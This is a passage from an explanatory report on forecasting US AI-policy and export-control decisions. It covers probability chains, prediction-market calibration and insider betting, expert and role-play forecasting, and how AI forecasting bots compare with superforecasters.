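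On 1 October 2026, an outsider who knew that Treasury wanted action on the remote-access rule and Commerce did not might have put the chance of approval at 60% and the chance of publication by 31 December, if approved, at 40%. If the chance that officials would withdraw or suspend the published rule was 15% in its first three months and 5% in the next three, it had about an 80% chance (0.85 × 0.95) of staying in force for six months. Multiplying the three estimates gives a total of about 19%. These numbers are guesses, and they matter less than how the total changes with each piece of news.

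| What has happened | Calculation | Chance of a rule that lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 19% |
| The president approves | 1 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 32% |
| BIS publishes the rule | 1 × 1 × 0.8 | 80% |

The approval would have made the bigger headline, but it adds only 13 points, because the weakest link comes after it. Publication adds 48.

If a forecaster gives each of the three steps an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%. At 70% each it is 34%, and at 60% it is 22%. People tend to underestimate how quickly moderate doubts accumulate, so a reader told that each step is "likely" can easily conclude that the whole sequence is likely too.

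Chains can also produce estimates that are too low. Someone who splits a decision into seven steps and gives each 80% ends up at 21%, however ordinary the decision is. This usually happens because the later probabilities don't assume that the earlier steps succeeded. If the president approves a measure against fierce opposition, he has shown that he cares about it, so publication is more likely than it looked beforehand. Three or four steps are enough for most questions, and it helps to estimate the final answer directly as well. A large gap between the two estimates means that one of them needs more work.

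The formula also covers only one attempt by one route. Three approvals, each with a 25% chance of publication, would give at most a 58% chance of at least one being published, by the same calculation as for repeated appeals to the president. The route can also change. Treasury wanted the November rule and apparently drafted it with the National Security Council, leaving Commerce to issue it.

A forecaster using the chain on 12 November would have set the probability of a rule too low. Commerce had published nothing within three months of the May approval, and nothing between August and November. With Laplace's correction, two failures in two attempts give (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 25%. BIS filed the rule four days later, so that forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.56. The earlier approvals had been secret, so delay had brought Lutnick no public criticism. By 12 November Axios had named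 him as the obstacle, Huang was leaving and Congress was asking questions. The Information had also reported, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, that Commerce was finalising a remote-access rule and that issuing it could help the department answer its critics. An estimate of 60% or more would have been reasonable, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

### Signs that an approved action will stall

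Four features of an approved action are worth checking before choosing the second probability in the chain.

- **The department that must issue it opposed it.** This is the strongest sign. Lutnick and Kessler were the losing side on the chip curbs and also the people who had to carry them out. If the opponents can't issue or block the document, their opposition matters much less after the decision.
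- **Nobody has a named task.** "Let's get it done" did not say who would draft what. Orders that give one official one document to produce have a much better record than instructions to a group.
- **There is no deadline.** Agencies often miss deadlines by days or weeks, but a date gives reporters and rivals something to ask about. The approvals of May and August had no public date, and few people outside the government could have known that anything was late.
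- **A summit or a trade negotiation is coming.** Officials can then delay in the name of diplomacy, as Trump suggested Lutnick had.

Commerce has also held back measures that let companies sell. After Trump agreed in May 2025 that the United Arab Emirates could buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, Lutnick reportedly withheld licences until the country finalised investments in the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Stocktwits, an investors' news site. The first approvals came about five months after the deal. So a department may agree with a policy and still delay it to get something from the other party in return for approval.

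The summit is the least reliable of the four signs. BIS filed the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. A forecaster who had ruled out any new chip controls until Trump returned would have been wrong. But domestic pressure was unusually strong that week, and the rule mostly applied to data centres outside China, which made it easier to issue before the meeting than a new ban on sales to Chinese companies would have been. For a measure aimed directly at China, with no scandal behind it, it still makes sense to move some probability from the weeks before a summit to the weeks after.

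## The record of prediction markets on policy questions

Forecasters can often get a probability from Kalshi and Polymarket, which sell contracts on executive orders, export controls, tariffs and court rulings. Newspapers quote the prices of these contracts as probabilities. Economists have tested such prices on hundreds of thousands of contracts, but most of those were about sport, cryptocurrency and elections. Only a small share concerned decisions that a few officials make in private, and traders' record on those is patchy.

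### From price to probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Commerce lifts a control by 1 July. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to profit by buying below 40 cents or selling above it. As people with different beliefs trade, the price should settle near their average belief, weighted by how much each person bets. Several costs and trading habits can keep the price away from the true probability.

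Fees are one reason small pricing errors can persist. Each Kalshi trade matches a maker, who posts an offer, with a taker, who accepts it, and the taker pays most of the fee, as How Gambling Works' *Kalshi’s Favorite Lie* explains. The standard taker's fee has been 7% of *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the price in dollars. On a 50-cent contract the fee is 1.75 cents, so a taker who thinks the right price is 51 cents has no financial reason to buy. On a 5-cent contract it is only a third of a cent, but that is almost 7% of the stake.

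Traders also lose the use of their money until the contract settles. If they can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar due in three years is worth 89 cents today. If an outcome has a true chance of 5% and its contract settles in three years, a bet against it is worth 0.95 × 89, or about 84 cents, so the price of "yes" can stay at 16 cents without anyone profiting by pushing it down. The effect is small over a few weeks, and smaller if the exchange pays interest on deposits.

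Thin trading can leave a price out of date. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* shows Polymarket's prices late on 24 June 2026, twelve days after Commerce's letter led Anthropic to switch the model off. The contract for a return by 1 July had jumped 37 points in a day to 65 cents. The contract for a return by 30 June had stayed at 41 cents because traders had put only $40 into it since it opened. Subtracting one price from the other would have given a 24% chance that the model would return on 1 July exactly. The model did return that day, but the 24% was not a meaningful forecast because the 30 June price was out of date.

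### Hundreds of millions of trades

Gamblers on horse races have long paid too much for outsiders and too little for favourites, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found the same bias in more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the closing date approached, but cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. The summary on Whelan's website reports very large average losses on contracts below 10 cents and small profits on some ranges of expensive contracts.

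People also systematically bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no", according to an analysis of 41.6 million Kalshi trades in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026). This habit matters even more for policy questions, because markets such as "Will Commerce withdraw the rule by March?" mostly settle "no".

The most detailed test by subject comes from Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fitted a curve that converts prices into the frequencies with which events actually happened:

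log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices match how often events happen. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so likely events happen more often than their prices imply and unlikely ones less often. If *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme.

Sports prices on Kalshi were close to correct in the last two days before closing, with *b* between 0.90 and 1.10. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every distance from closing, with *b* at 1.83 between two days and a month before closing and 1.73 more than a month before. Across all subjects, prices more than a month from closing were the most compressed toward 50%. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%.

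Le also divided political contracts into subgroups. The Trump administration subgroup is the closest to the executive decisions that concern a policy forecaster, and its *b* ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left. The figures below show how *b* values in that range adjust a price, leaving out the small correction from *a*.

| Price | All political contracts a week out (*b* = 1.83) | Trump administration, lowest *b* (0.54) | Trump administration, highest *b* (1.64) |
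|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 7% | 32% | 9% |
| 70 cents | 83% | 61% | 80% |
| 90 cents | 98% | 77% | 97% |

There is a good case for adjusting a 70-cent price on an election contract up towards 80%. If the contract is about what the administration will do, the right correction might be 10 points up or 9 points down, so it is better not to adjust the price.

Political contracts on Kalshi had the best (lowest) Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sport. Always forecasting the average frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.24. The low score reflects how much is known about elections, which have polls and many one-sided races. But politics was by far the worst subject on calibration alone, with an average gap of 12 points between price and frequency, compared with under one point for sport.

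More money did not make political prices more accurate. In Le's Kalshi data, trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the truth than single-contract trades, though this did not hold on Polymarket. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 markets, with $2.4 billion at stake, during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, it found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt capped each person's stake at $850, while Polymarket took far more money than the other two. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges.

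Very little of this record concerns executive decisions. Le's 210,608 Kalshi contracts included 6,609 on politics, mostly about elections and announcements. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) sorted 22,185 political contracts on Polymarket by topic. More than a third were about whether a politician would say a particular word, and almost a quarter were about elections. Military action, appointments, foreign affairs and central banks followed, and regulation was not in the top six. The report separates out 7,547 contracts whose outcomes an institution or a small group decides. It tests only large bets on unlikely outcomes, so it gives no Brier score for these contracts, and anyone who wants one has to collect cases by hand.

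### Two rulings and a ban

The best-known failure involved the US Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the requirement in President Obama's health-care law that most Americans buy insurance. Traders on Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland, bet on whether the court would strike it down. East Idaho News' *Betting Markets Predict Supreme Court Will Strike Down Individual Mandate* gives the price as 35% on 25 March, the day before the justices began to hear arguments. Two days after the hearings it was above 60%, because several justices had sounded hostile to the law. It reached almost 80% in early June and was at about 70% just before the court upheld the requirement on 28 June, according to HuffPost's *Can we all agree now that there's not so much wisdom* (2012).

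Those prices have Brier scores of 0.12 in March, 0.64 at the peak and 0.49 on the last morning. A forecast of 100% that the law would survive would have scored 0. One failure cannot show that the traders were badly calibrated. CBS News later reported that Chief Justice John Roberts first sided with the justices who wanted to strike down the requirement, then changed his mind. If so, 70% may have been a fair price for part of that spring. The economist Koleman Strumpf had warned before the ruling that decisions by "small groups of people in a closed room" are hard to forecast, though he still thought Intrade was probably the best guide available.

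A smaller contest points the same way. ABA Journal's *Trading Website and FantasySCOTUS Differ over Chances of Health Law Smackdown* reported that when Intrade's odds of the requirement being struck down were 61%, about 52% of the players in FantasySCOTUS, a game in which lawyers and students predict the court's rulings, expected that outcome. Market odds and a share of players measure different things, but the players, who staked nothing, were less swayed by the hearings.

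The Supreme Court hearing on Trump's emergency tariffs helped traders predict the ruling. Before the hearing on 5 November 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put his chance of winning at roughly 40% to 50%. It fell to around 30% after conservative justices asked sceptical questions. The court struck the tariffs down in February 2026, so the Brier score (where lower is better) was 0.09 for the later price and 0.16 to 0.25 for the earlier ones. A forecast of "no change", meaning that the tariffs would survive, would have scored 1.

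The same sort of public signal misled traders in one case and helped them in the other. Disputes inside an administration seldom provide even this unreliable signal, because outsiders don't hear the president question his advisers. Contracts on court rulings should therefore be easier to price than contracts on executive orders.

The TikTok ban was hard to forecast for another reason. On 1 February 2025 the law against the app was in force, but the Justice Department had orders not to enforce it. Existing users could open the app, but new users could not download it from Apple or Google. Whether TikTok had been "banned" depended on which of these facts the contract's rules counted, so a trader who foresaw all four could still have lost. The price of such a contract is partly a forecast of how the market's judges will apply its rules, as with the federal-review contracts of June 2026.

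### When would Fable return?

The 2026 contracts on Claude Fable 5 are the best test so far of prediction markets on AI policy. Both exchanges offered a series of deadlines, traders put real money into the main ones, and the event was easy to recognise. Polymarket's rules required Anthropic to make the model publicly accessible in the United States, so the limited access to its sister model Mythos in late June did not count.

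Prices for a return by about 1 July moved a great deal in ten days.

| Date (June 2026) | Exchange | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Polymarket | 76 cents |
| About 17 | Kalshi | 57 cents |
| 18 | Kalshi | 69 cents |
| 22 | Kalshi | 41 cents, from 62 the day before |
| 23 | Kalshi | 36 cents |
| 23 | Polymarket | 28 cents |
| 24 | Polymarket | 65 cents |

The first price comes from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 26?* and matches the 78.5% that CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) recorded earlier the same day. Kalshi published the second price on its news site. Octagon AI's record of Kalshi's later prices is useful, but the machine-written reasons it gives for each move are not. It attributes one fall to a change in Anthropic's pricing after access returned on 18 June, although access had not returned.

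No public announcement of a date explains the jump on 24 June. Anthropic was in talks with several agencies, and some traders may have heard that the talks were going well. The optimism had faded by the afternoon of 30 June, when Polymarket opened a new contract for 3 July at about 24 cents, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*. An opening price reflects little money, but Commerce lifted the controls that same day, and the contract was at 99 cents by the next afternoon.

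Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of public access to 1 July, so all the June deadlines were missed. Kalshi's contracts for 15 and 20 June settled as no, and so did Polymarket's for 17 June, as Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 17?* records. The wording mattered for the deadlines around the end of the month. Kalshi's contract required a return "before" 1 July and closed at midnight on 30 June, so under its terms the answer was no. Polymarket's used "by" 1 July and included that day, so the answer was yes. On 23 June traders paid 36 cents on Kalshi for the shorter period and about 28 cents on Polymarket for the longer one. The Polymarket contract should not have been cheaper, since it covered an extra day, though the snapshots may be some hours apart.

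The scores below use the contracts with meaningful trading at each date. "No change" means a forecast of a 0% chance that the model would return by the deadline.

| Snapshot | Deadlines, prices and results | Traders | No change | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June, Polymarket | 22 June 57% (no); 26 June 68% (no); 1 July 76% (yes) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| About 17 June, Kalshi | Before 1 July 57% (no); 10 July 67% (yes); 17 July 75% (yes) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
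| 23 June, Kalshi | Before 27 June 20% (no); 1 July 36% (no); 10 July 55% (yes); 17 July 74% (yes); 24 July 82% (yes) | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 24 June, Polymarket | 26 June 25% (no); 1 July 65% (yes); 31 July 91% (yes) | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Three days into the suspension, traders did worse than someone who said 50% each time. They correctly expected the controls to be brief, but thought they would end a week or so earlier than they did. Later, traders easily beat both the 50% forecast and a forecast of "no change". Part of that improvement is real, since they had learned that a quick deal had not happened, but part comes from the choice of deadlines. The later snapshots include dates well into July, which a "no change" forecast was bound to get wrong once the model came back.

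A base rate would have done about as well as the traders on 15 June. Excluding the Fable case, officials had reversed two of four controls on single companies within three months, which gives a 50% chance of reversal after Laplace's correction. Spread evenly over the three months, that implies a 5% chance of a return by 22 June, 8% by 26 June and 10% by 1 July, for a score of 0.27. The base rate's estimates were far too low and the traders' were too high, and both scored about the same as a coin toss. All four rows describe one decision, so they count as a single case.

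### Bets by people who know

An official who has seen a signed order can bet on it before the public learns of it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective argues that the risk of insider betting is greatest when an institution prepares the decision, because many people know about it in advance. Few people have advance knowledge of a choice that one politician makes privately, such as which word to use in a speech. An executive order on AI that agencies have read in draft falls into the higher-risk group.

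To look for signs of this, the group examined 66,425 Polymarket bets of at least $2,500, each placed by one trader within an hour at 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% won.

| Who decided the outcome | Large bets on unlikely outcomes | Share that won |
|---|---|---|
| An institution or small group | 8,658 | 27.6% |
| One politician | 422 | 14.7% |
| Voters | 11,438 | 23.5% |

Among contracts on military action, 51.8% of such bets won, although no one had paid more than 35 cents, so prices alone can't explain the win rate. The 27.6% for institutions is weaker evidence, because it includes the military contracts and is only four points above the figure for elections, where almost nobody can have inside information. The bets are also not independent. The American strike on Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025 made the contracts for Saturday, Sunday and Monday all pay out. Traders had placed 19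 large "yes" bets on those three contracts, worth $164,292, mostly in the hours before the strike. Eight accounts made $1.8 million.

Cases of suspected insider trading became more prominent in 2026. International Intrigue's *Why governments are panicking about prediction markets* lists a new account that made $436,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro a day before it happened, six new accounts that made $1.2 million by betting on the date of an American attack on Iran, and a trader who made $21 million by betting that Trump would soften his tariffs 18 minutes before he did. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported that in April new anonymous accounts profited from well-timed bets on a ceasefire with Iran. Each of these bets might have been lucky, and a good guess after a day of news is hard to distinguish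 from a bet based on a tip.

The White House reminded its staff by email that using non-public government information to bet on Kalshi or Polymarket is a crime. Michael Selig, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, promised to crack down on insider trading. Both exchanges then explicitly banned bets based on confidential information or illegal tips, and Polymarket removed some contracts about war, according to ForkLog. Kalshi's Fable contract barred anyone with material non-public information from trading.

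Enforcement may be weak. The gambling lawyer Daniel Wallach told Fortune (2026) that the CFTC had filled only one of its five commissioner seats and had lost a quarter of its staff in a year, and he doubted that it would impose real consequences. Donald Trump Jr. is a paid adviser to Kalshi and a large investor in Polymarket through his venture capital firm. A forecaster should assume that some insiders trade.

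Some people think officials' bets help everyone else, since a price that includes an official's knowledge is a better forecast. Polymarket's bets are public, so other traders can copy them. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* describes one suspicious bet hours before the 2025 strikes on Iran. A bot followed it with $200,000 and a large trader with $100,000, which would have made the price more accurate for people with no source in the Pentagon.

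Bartlett's results partly ease the worry that insiders will take money from market makers, the traders who post offers, and cause them to leave or widen the gap between buying and selling prices, making prices less accurate when insiders aren't trading. Informed trades moved prices more in contracts about a single person or company than in broad ones, but that gap was only slightly wider. Market makers also earned twice as much per contract in the narrower contracts because casual bettors kept overpaying for "yes", so they have no reason to leave while that continues.

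A better objection is about timing. In the Collective's military contracts, successful long-shot bets clustered in the last twelve hours before settlement, when even insiders could be confident that plans would not change. That is too late to help a forecaster who has to give a probability three weeks ahead. The objection is stronger for decisions that can stall, where knowing that a rule has been approved is much less useful than knowing when it will be published. Anyone who learned in May 2026 that Trump had approved curbs on chips for Megaspeed, and bet on a rule by the end of summer, would have lost, because Commerce did not issue one until November.

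A trader with no inside information can place a conspicuous bet, wait for others to treat it as a leak, and sell to them at a higher price. An official who has bet on the date of a decision might also try to make it happen on that date. Even if both are rare, they make it hard to tell what a sudden price move without public news means.

### How much weight a price deserves

One way to use a price is to average it with an estimate made without looking at it:

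forecast = *w* × price + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

The weight *w* should depend on how much money is behind the price, how closely the contract matches the question, and how far away the deadline is. The numbers below are judgements based on the studies and cases above, because there are too few executive decisions to estimate them statistically.

| Feature of the contract | Multiply by |
|---|---|
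| More than $100,000 traded | 0.7 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 traded | 0.5 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 traded | 0.2 |
| Less than $1,000 traded | 0 |
| Rules match the question | 1 |
| Rules differ in a date, a term or the type of action | 0.5 |
| Traders already disagree about what counts | 0 |
| Closes within a month | 1 |
| Closes in one to three months | 0.8 |
| Closes later | 0.5 |

Even the best contract gets only 0.7, because the exchange with the most money was the least accurate in 2024 and large political trades on Kalshi were no better informed than small ones. Volume mainly shows whether the price is up to date. The thresholds exclude many contracts, since half of Polymarket's political markets had less than about $26,500 in bets.

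Two exchanges can settle contracts on the same simple event differently. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes how the two exchanges disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket paid out on yes, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. The same kind of disagreement could arise over what counts as a "voluntary framework". When a contract differs from the forecast question only by a date, forecasters can often interpolate between two deadlines and treat the result as a match.

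On 24 June, the rule would have given the 65-cent price of the Fable contract for 1 July a weight of 0.7, because traders had put more than $100,000 into it and it had a week to run. A forecaster whose own estimate was 30% would have ended up at 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30, or about 55%. The 41-cent price for 30 June would have had no weight, because that contract had only $40 of trading.

The weighting rule has less effect on the questions that policy forecasters ask most often. The base rate for BIS withdrawing or suspending its November 2026 rule on remote access by 17 February 2027 was about 15%. If a contract on whether BIS would loosen "any" chip control by then were priced at 30 cents, with $15,000 traded, its weight would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2, and the forecast would rise only to 18%. Buyers of "yes" have lost most heavily on contracts priced under 10 cents, so those prices are better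 treated as upper limits than averaged into the forecast.

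## Expert judgement, role-play and AI forecasters

Most disputes inside a cabinet have no prediction market, or have one with too little money in it to be useful. In those cases, a forecaster can ask specialists, people with good forecasting records, volunteers who act out the dispute, or an AI system. Researchers have measured the accuracy of all four, but seldom on decisions that officials within one government disagreed about.

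### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going, so he began collecting predictions that he could check. By 2005, when he published *Expert Political Judgment*, he had about 28,000 from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes the specialists as "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Simple rules that extended recent trends outperformed the specialists, and specialists on a country did no better than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions forecast better than those who explained everything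 with one big theory.

A former official's opinion about who will win a fight over AI policy therefore deserves little weight. The same person may still be an excellent source on who is involved and what each wants, a kind of knowledge Tetlock did not test.

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast about 500 questions on world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of volunteers. After the first year they picked the best 2% of the volunteers and called them superforecasters. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, the superforecasters had averaged about 0.125 and the other volunteers about 0.185. Luck could explain some of that gap, because the researchers chose the superforecasters for their scores, but the superforecasters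 stayed well ahead in later years.

Some of their skill came from habits other people can copy. They started from a base rate, split large questions into smaller ones, and changed their forecasts often, usually by a few points at a time. About an hour of training in such methods improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10% over a year, and volunteers working in teams did better than those working alone.

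The questions were mostly about elections, wars, treaties, economies and whether leaders would stay in office. Hardly any were about which of two departments would prevail in a dispute. Some did depend on a few people deciding in private, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon, so the results are relevant to discretionary decisions. But a good record on questions like these largely shows that a forecaster knows when to expect no change, and is weaker evidence that they can predict whether Treasury or Commerce will prevail.

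### Acting out the conflict

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) tested several forecasting methods on six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay strike and a steel company's argument over whether to buy new plants. For each conflict, all participants received the same description and the same list of possible decisions.

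Some participants, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and 21 of them sent predictions. The remaining participants acted out the conflicts. Each received one role, read about it before reading about the dispute, and then met the other players to argue until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green took some of the student results from earlier experiments by his collaborator J. Scott Armstrong. The figures below show how often each method picked the actual decision.

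| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government money | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer's plan for a sales partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company and a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
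| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Unaided judgement was about as accurate as guessing. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) covered eight conflicts and found that game theorists no longer did better than students without a method. The game theorists were right 31% of the time and the students 32%, while role-play stayed at 62%.

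The game theorists had one great success, the drug company, because its board members were all on the same side and nobody represented the consumers. In the other five conflicts, people with opposing interests had to deal with each other. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, calculated that the game theorists were right 28% of the time in those five, and the role-players 61%. By analogy, a forecaster may be able to predict a letter that Commerce can send on its own by working out what Commerce wants. An order that rival departments must agree on is more like the other five conflicts.

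The steel case is the one most like a cabinet dispute. A committee of ten senior managers with conflicting interests had to choose how many plants to buy, and they bought two. Most of the game theorists predicted none, but 10 of 17 student groups role-playing the managers chose two. In one session, Green cast natural leaders as chairman and gave the financial roles to students who were good with numbers, which made no noticeable difference. Five of those eight groups were right, compared with five of the other nine.

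Green also tested structured analogies, in which experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one is, and say which possible decision each one points to. Someone else then turns the ratings into a forecast by a fixed rule. According to *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, these forecasts were right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong later reported about 60% for experts who could name at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Few people have direct experience of two cases like the Anthropic letter, so 45% is the more realistic figure for AI policy. Green and Armstrong also found that asking people to imagine themselves in each party's position worked about as well as guessing, so the benefit of role-play seems to come from the interaction between players.

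The 158 role-plays in the first study covered only six conflicts, so they are closer to six tests than to 158. Role-play still beat unaided judgement in all six, which would happen by luck only once in 64 times if the two methods were equally good. The choice of conflicts is a more serious problem. When only 5% of readers pick the real decision and a random guess would be right 33% of the time, the decision was surprising. A set with many surprising decisions favours any method that does not rely on first impressions, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary disputes. Participants also chose from a short list written by someone who knew the answer. In a live dispute, the forecaster has to write the list and may leave out the compromise that officials eventually reach.

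### Running one for a cabinet dispute

For example, a role-play could follow Green's procedure, with a few changes, to forecast whether Washington will again extend its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which is due to return on 10 January 2027.

1. **Write the description.** Two or three neutral pages should cover the dispute up to today. Someone without a favourite outcome should write them.
2. **List the outcomes.** Here these might be a long extension, a short one, a narrower rule, and the return of the full rule. "No decision" needs no separate entry because it brings the rule back.
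3. **Assign the roles.** Include everyone who must approve the decision or can reach the president alone, and give each player a paragraph on what that person wants. In this case the list would include the treasury secretary, who runs the trade talks, and the commerce secretary, whose department wrote the rule.
4. **Let people talk privately first.** Green encouraged this before the steel committee met. For a cabinet, players should be able to visit the president one at a time, since that is how Sacks stopped the signing in May 2026.
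5. **Stop after about an hour.** If a group has not decided, its members write down what they think it would have decided.
6. **Repeat with new players.** Ten groups give a rough probability, while one group gives an anecdote.

If seven of ten groups choose an extension of either length, Laplace's correction for two possible answers gives a probability of (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 67%. Because students can play the parts, Green estimated that ten role-plays take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description.

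Using real names in role-play can cause problems. One of Green's volunteers withdrew because he did not want to play a real person, and Green then changed the names. Players may also imitate a politician they have seen on television instead of pursuing the goals in their role description. Disguising the names reduces this risk, but it also hides what people know about how a particular president makes decisions. Role-play therefore suits disputes that officials are likely to settle among themselves. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* adds that it predicts best when two opposing parties are responding to a large change. If a phone call to the president may settle the dispute, role-play can show what the officials would probably have agreed without the call, and the forecaster has to estimate the call's effect separately.

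A language model could play every part and run a hundred meetings in the time that students need for one, but there is little evidence to support using one this way. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national-security experts, playing in teams, with language models that simulated such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The choices were broadly similar, but the models differed from people in particular actions, and their simulated discussions contained too little disagreement, which would be damaging in a forecast about factions. Today's models are far better, but the experiment did not compare either group with a real decision, so it could not show whether simulated officials forecast well. Testing models on past disputes is difficult because their training data usually includes the outcomes. Forecasters should record the simulated results on unresolved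 questions for a while before relying on them.

### Crowds on AI policy

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many volunteers and publish a combined figure. They cover more policy questions than the markets do, but few of their AI-policy questions have been about discretionary decisions.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the research organisation RAND, asked whether the United States would enact a law before 1 January 2026 that substantively regulated AI or authorised its regulation. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and Congress passed no such law. The resulting Brier score of 0.0001 is weak evidence of the crowd's skill, because RAND took the forecast just before the question closed, when the answer was nearly certain. A forecast of no change would have scored a perfect 0. A 1% forecast eight months earlier would have been better evidence of skill than one first reached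 in December.

The question was well worded. It excluded executive orders, agency rules made under existing law, and voluntary guidelines, and its background notes explained why a pending act against fake intimate images did not count as regulating AI systems directly. But these exclusions left out nearly everything the US government did about AI in 2025. Someone who followed only this question would have been right about Congress but learned nothing about chip exports, the Diffusion Rule or the order against state AI laws.

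Metaculus's broader question, on a federal statute or executive order during 2026, covered more of the relevant decisions, and its forecast was 21% in June. That forecast cannot be scored until the question resolves. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed have resolved as no, so forecasters there need a Brier score below 0.21 to do better than someone who answers 30% every time.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' predictions. Its best evidence on official decisions is about the Federal Reserve, where a committee votes on interest rates. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes an episode in which prominent news moved other forecasts, while its superforecasters barely changed theirs because the Fed had given no signal, and they were right. However, central banks explain their thinking in public before they vote, which Commerce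 seldom does before it writes to a company. Good Judgment also has an interest in the result, and one episode is not enough to establish a track record.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from experts, Metaculus users and three commercial AI systems on the same American political events. This is the right design, because no source can do better by getting easier questions. But it has expert forecasts for only six main events, which is too few to rank the sources.

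### AI forecasters

Until 2025 professional forecasters were clearly better than AI systems. Metaculus runs a regular contest between its paid professionals and bots that search the news and produce probabilities. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to what happened, and zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the ten best bots together scored −20.03 against a team of ten professionals. On average, the professionals had given the actual outcome about 22% more probability, for example 61% where the bots gave 50%.

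The gap between the professionals and the bots shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the summer gap was far too small to show which side was better. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

AI systems have also done well in open contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, when the Metaculus Cup for summer 2026 was nearly over. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make these bots. When the contest ended in September, AI had taken first and second place, which no AI had done before. Rankings in the Cup depend partly on how many questions a competitor answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025,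 but only 51 competitors had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among them. To finish first and second in 2026, AI systems also had to beat the people who answered the most questions.

Results are similar on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. Harford reports scores on an index where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general chatbots a little over 61. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.10 for the first two groups and 0.14 to 0.15 for the others. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it is collecting new human forecasts. The institute's *AI models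 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the result as parity, and the two contests at Metaculus support that.

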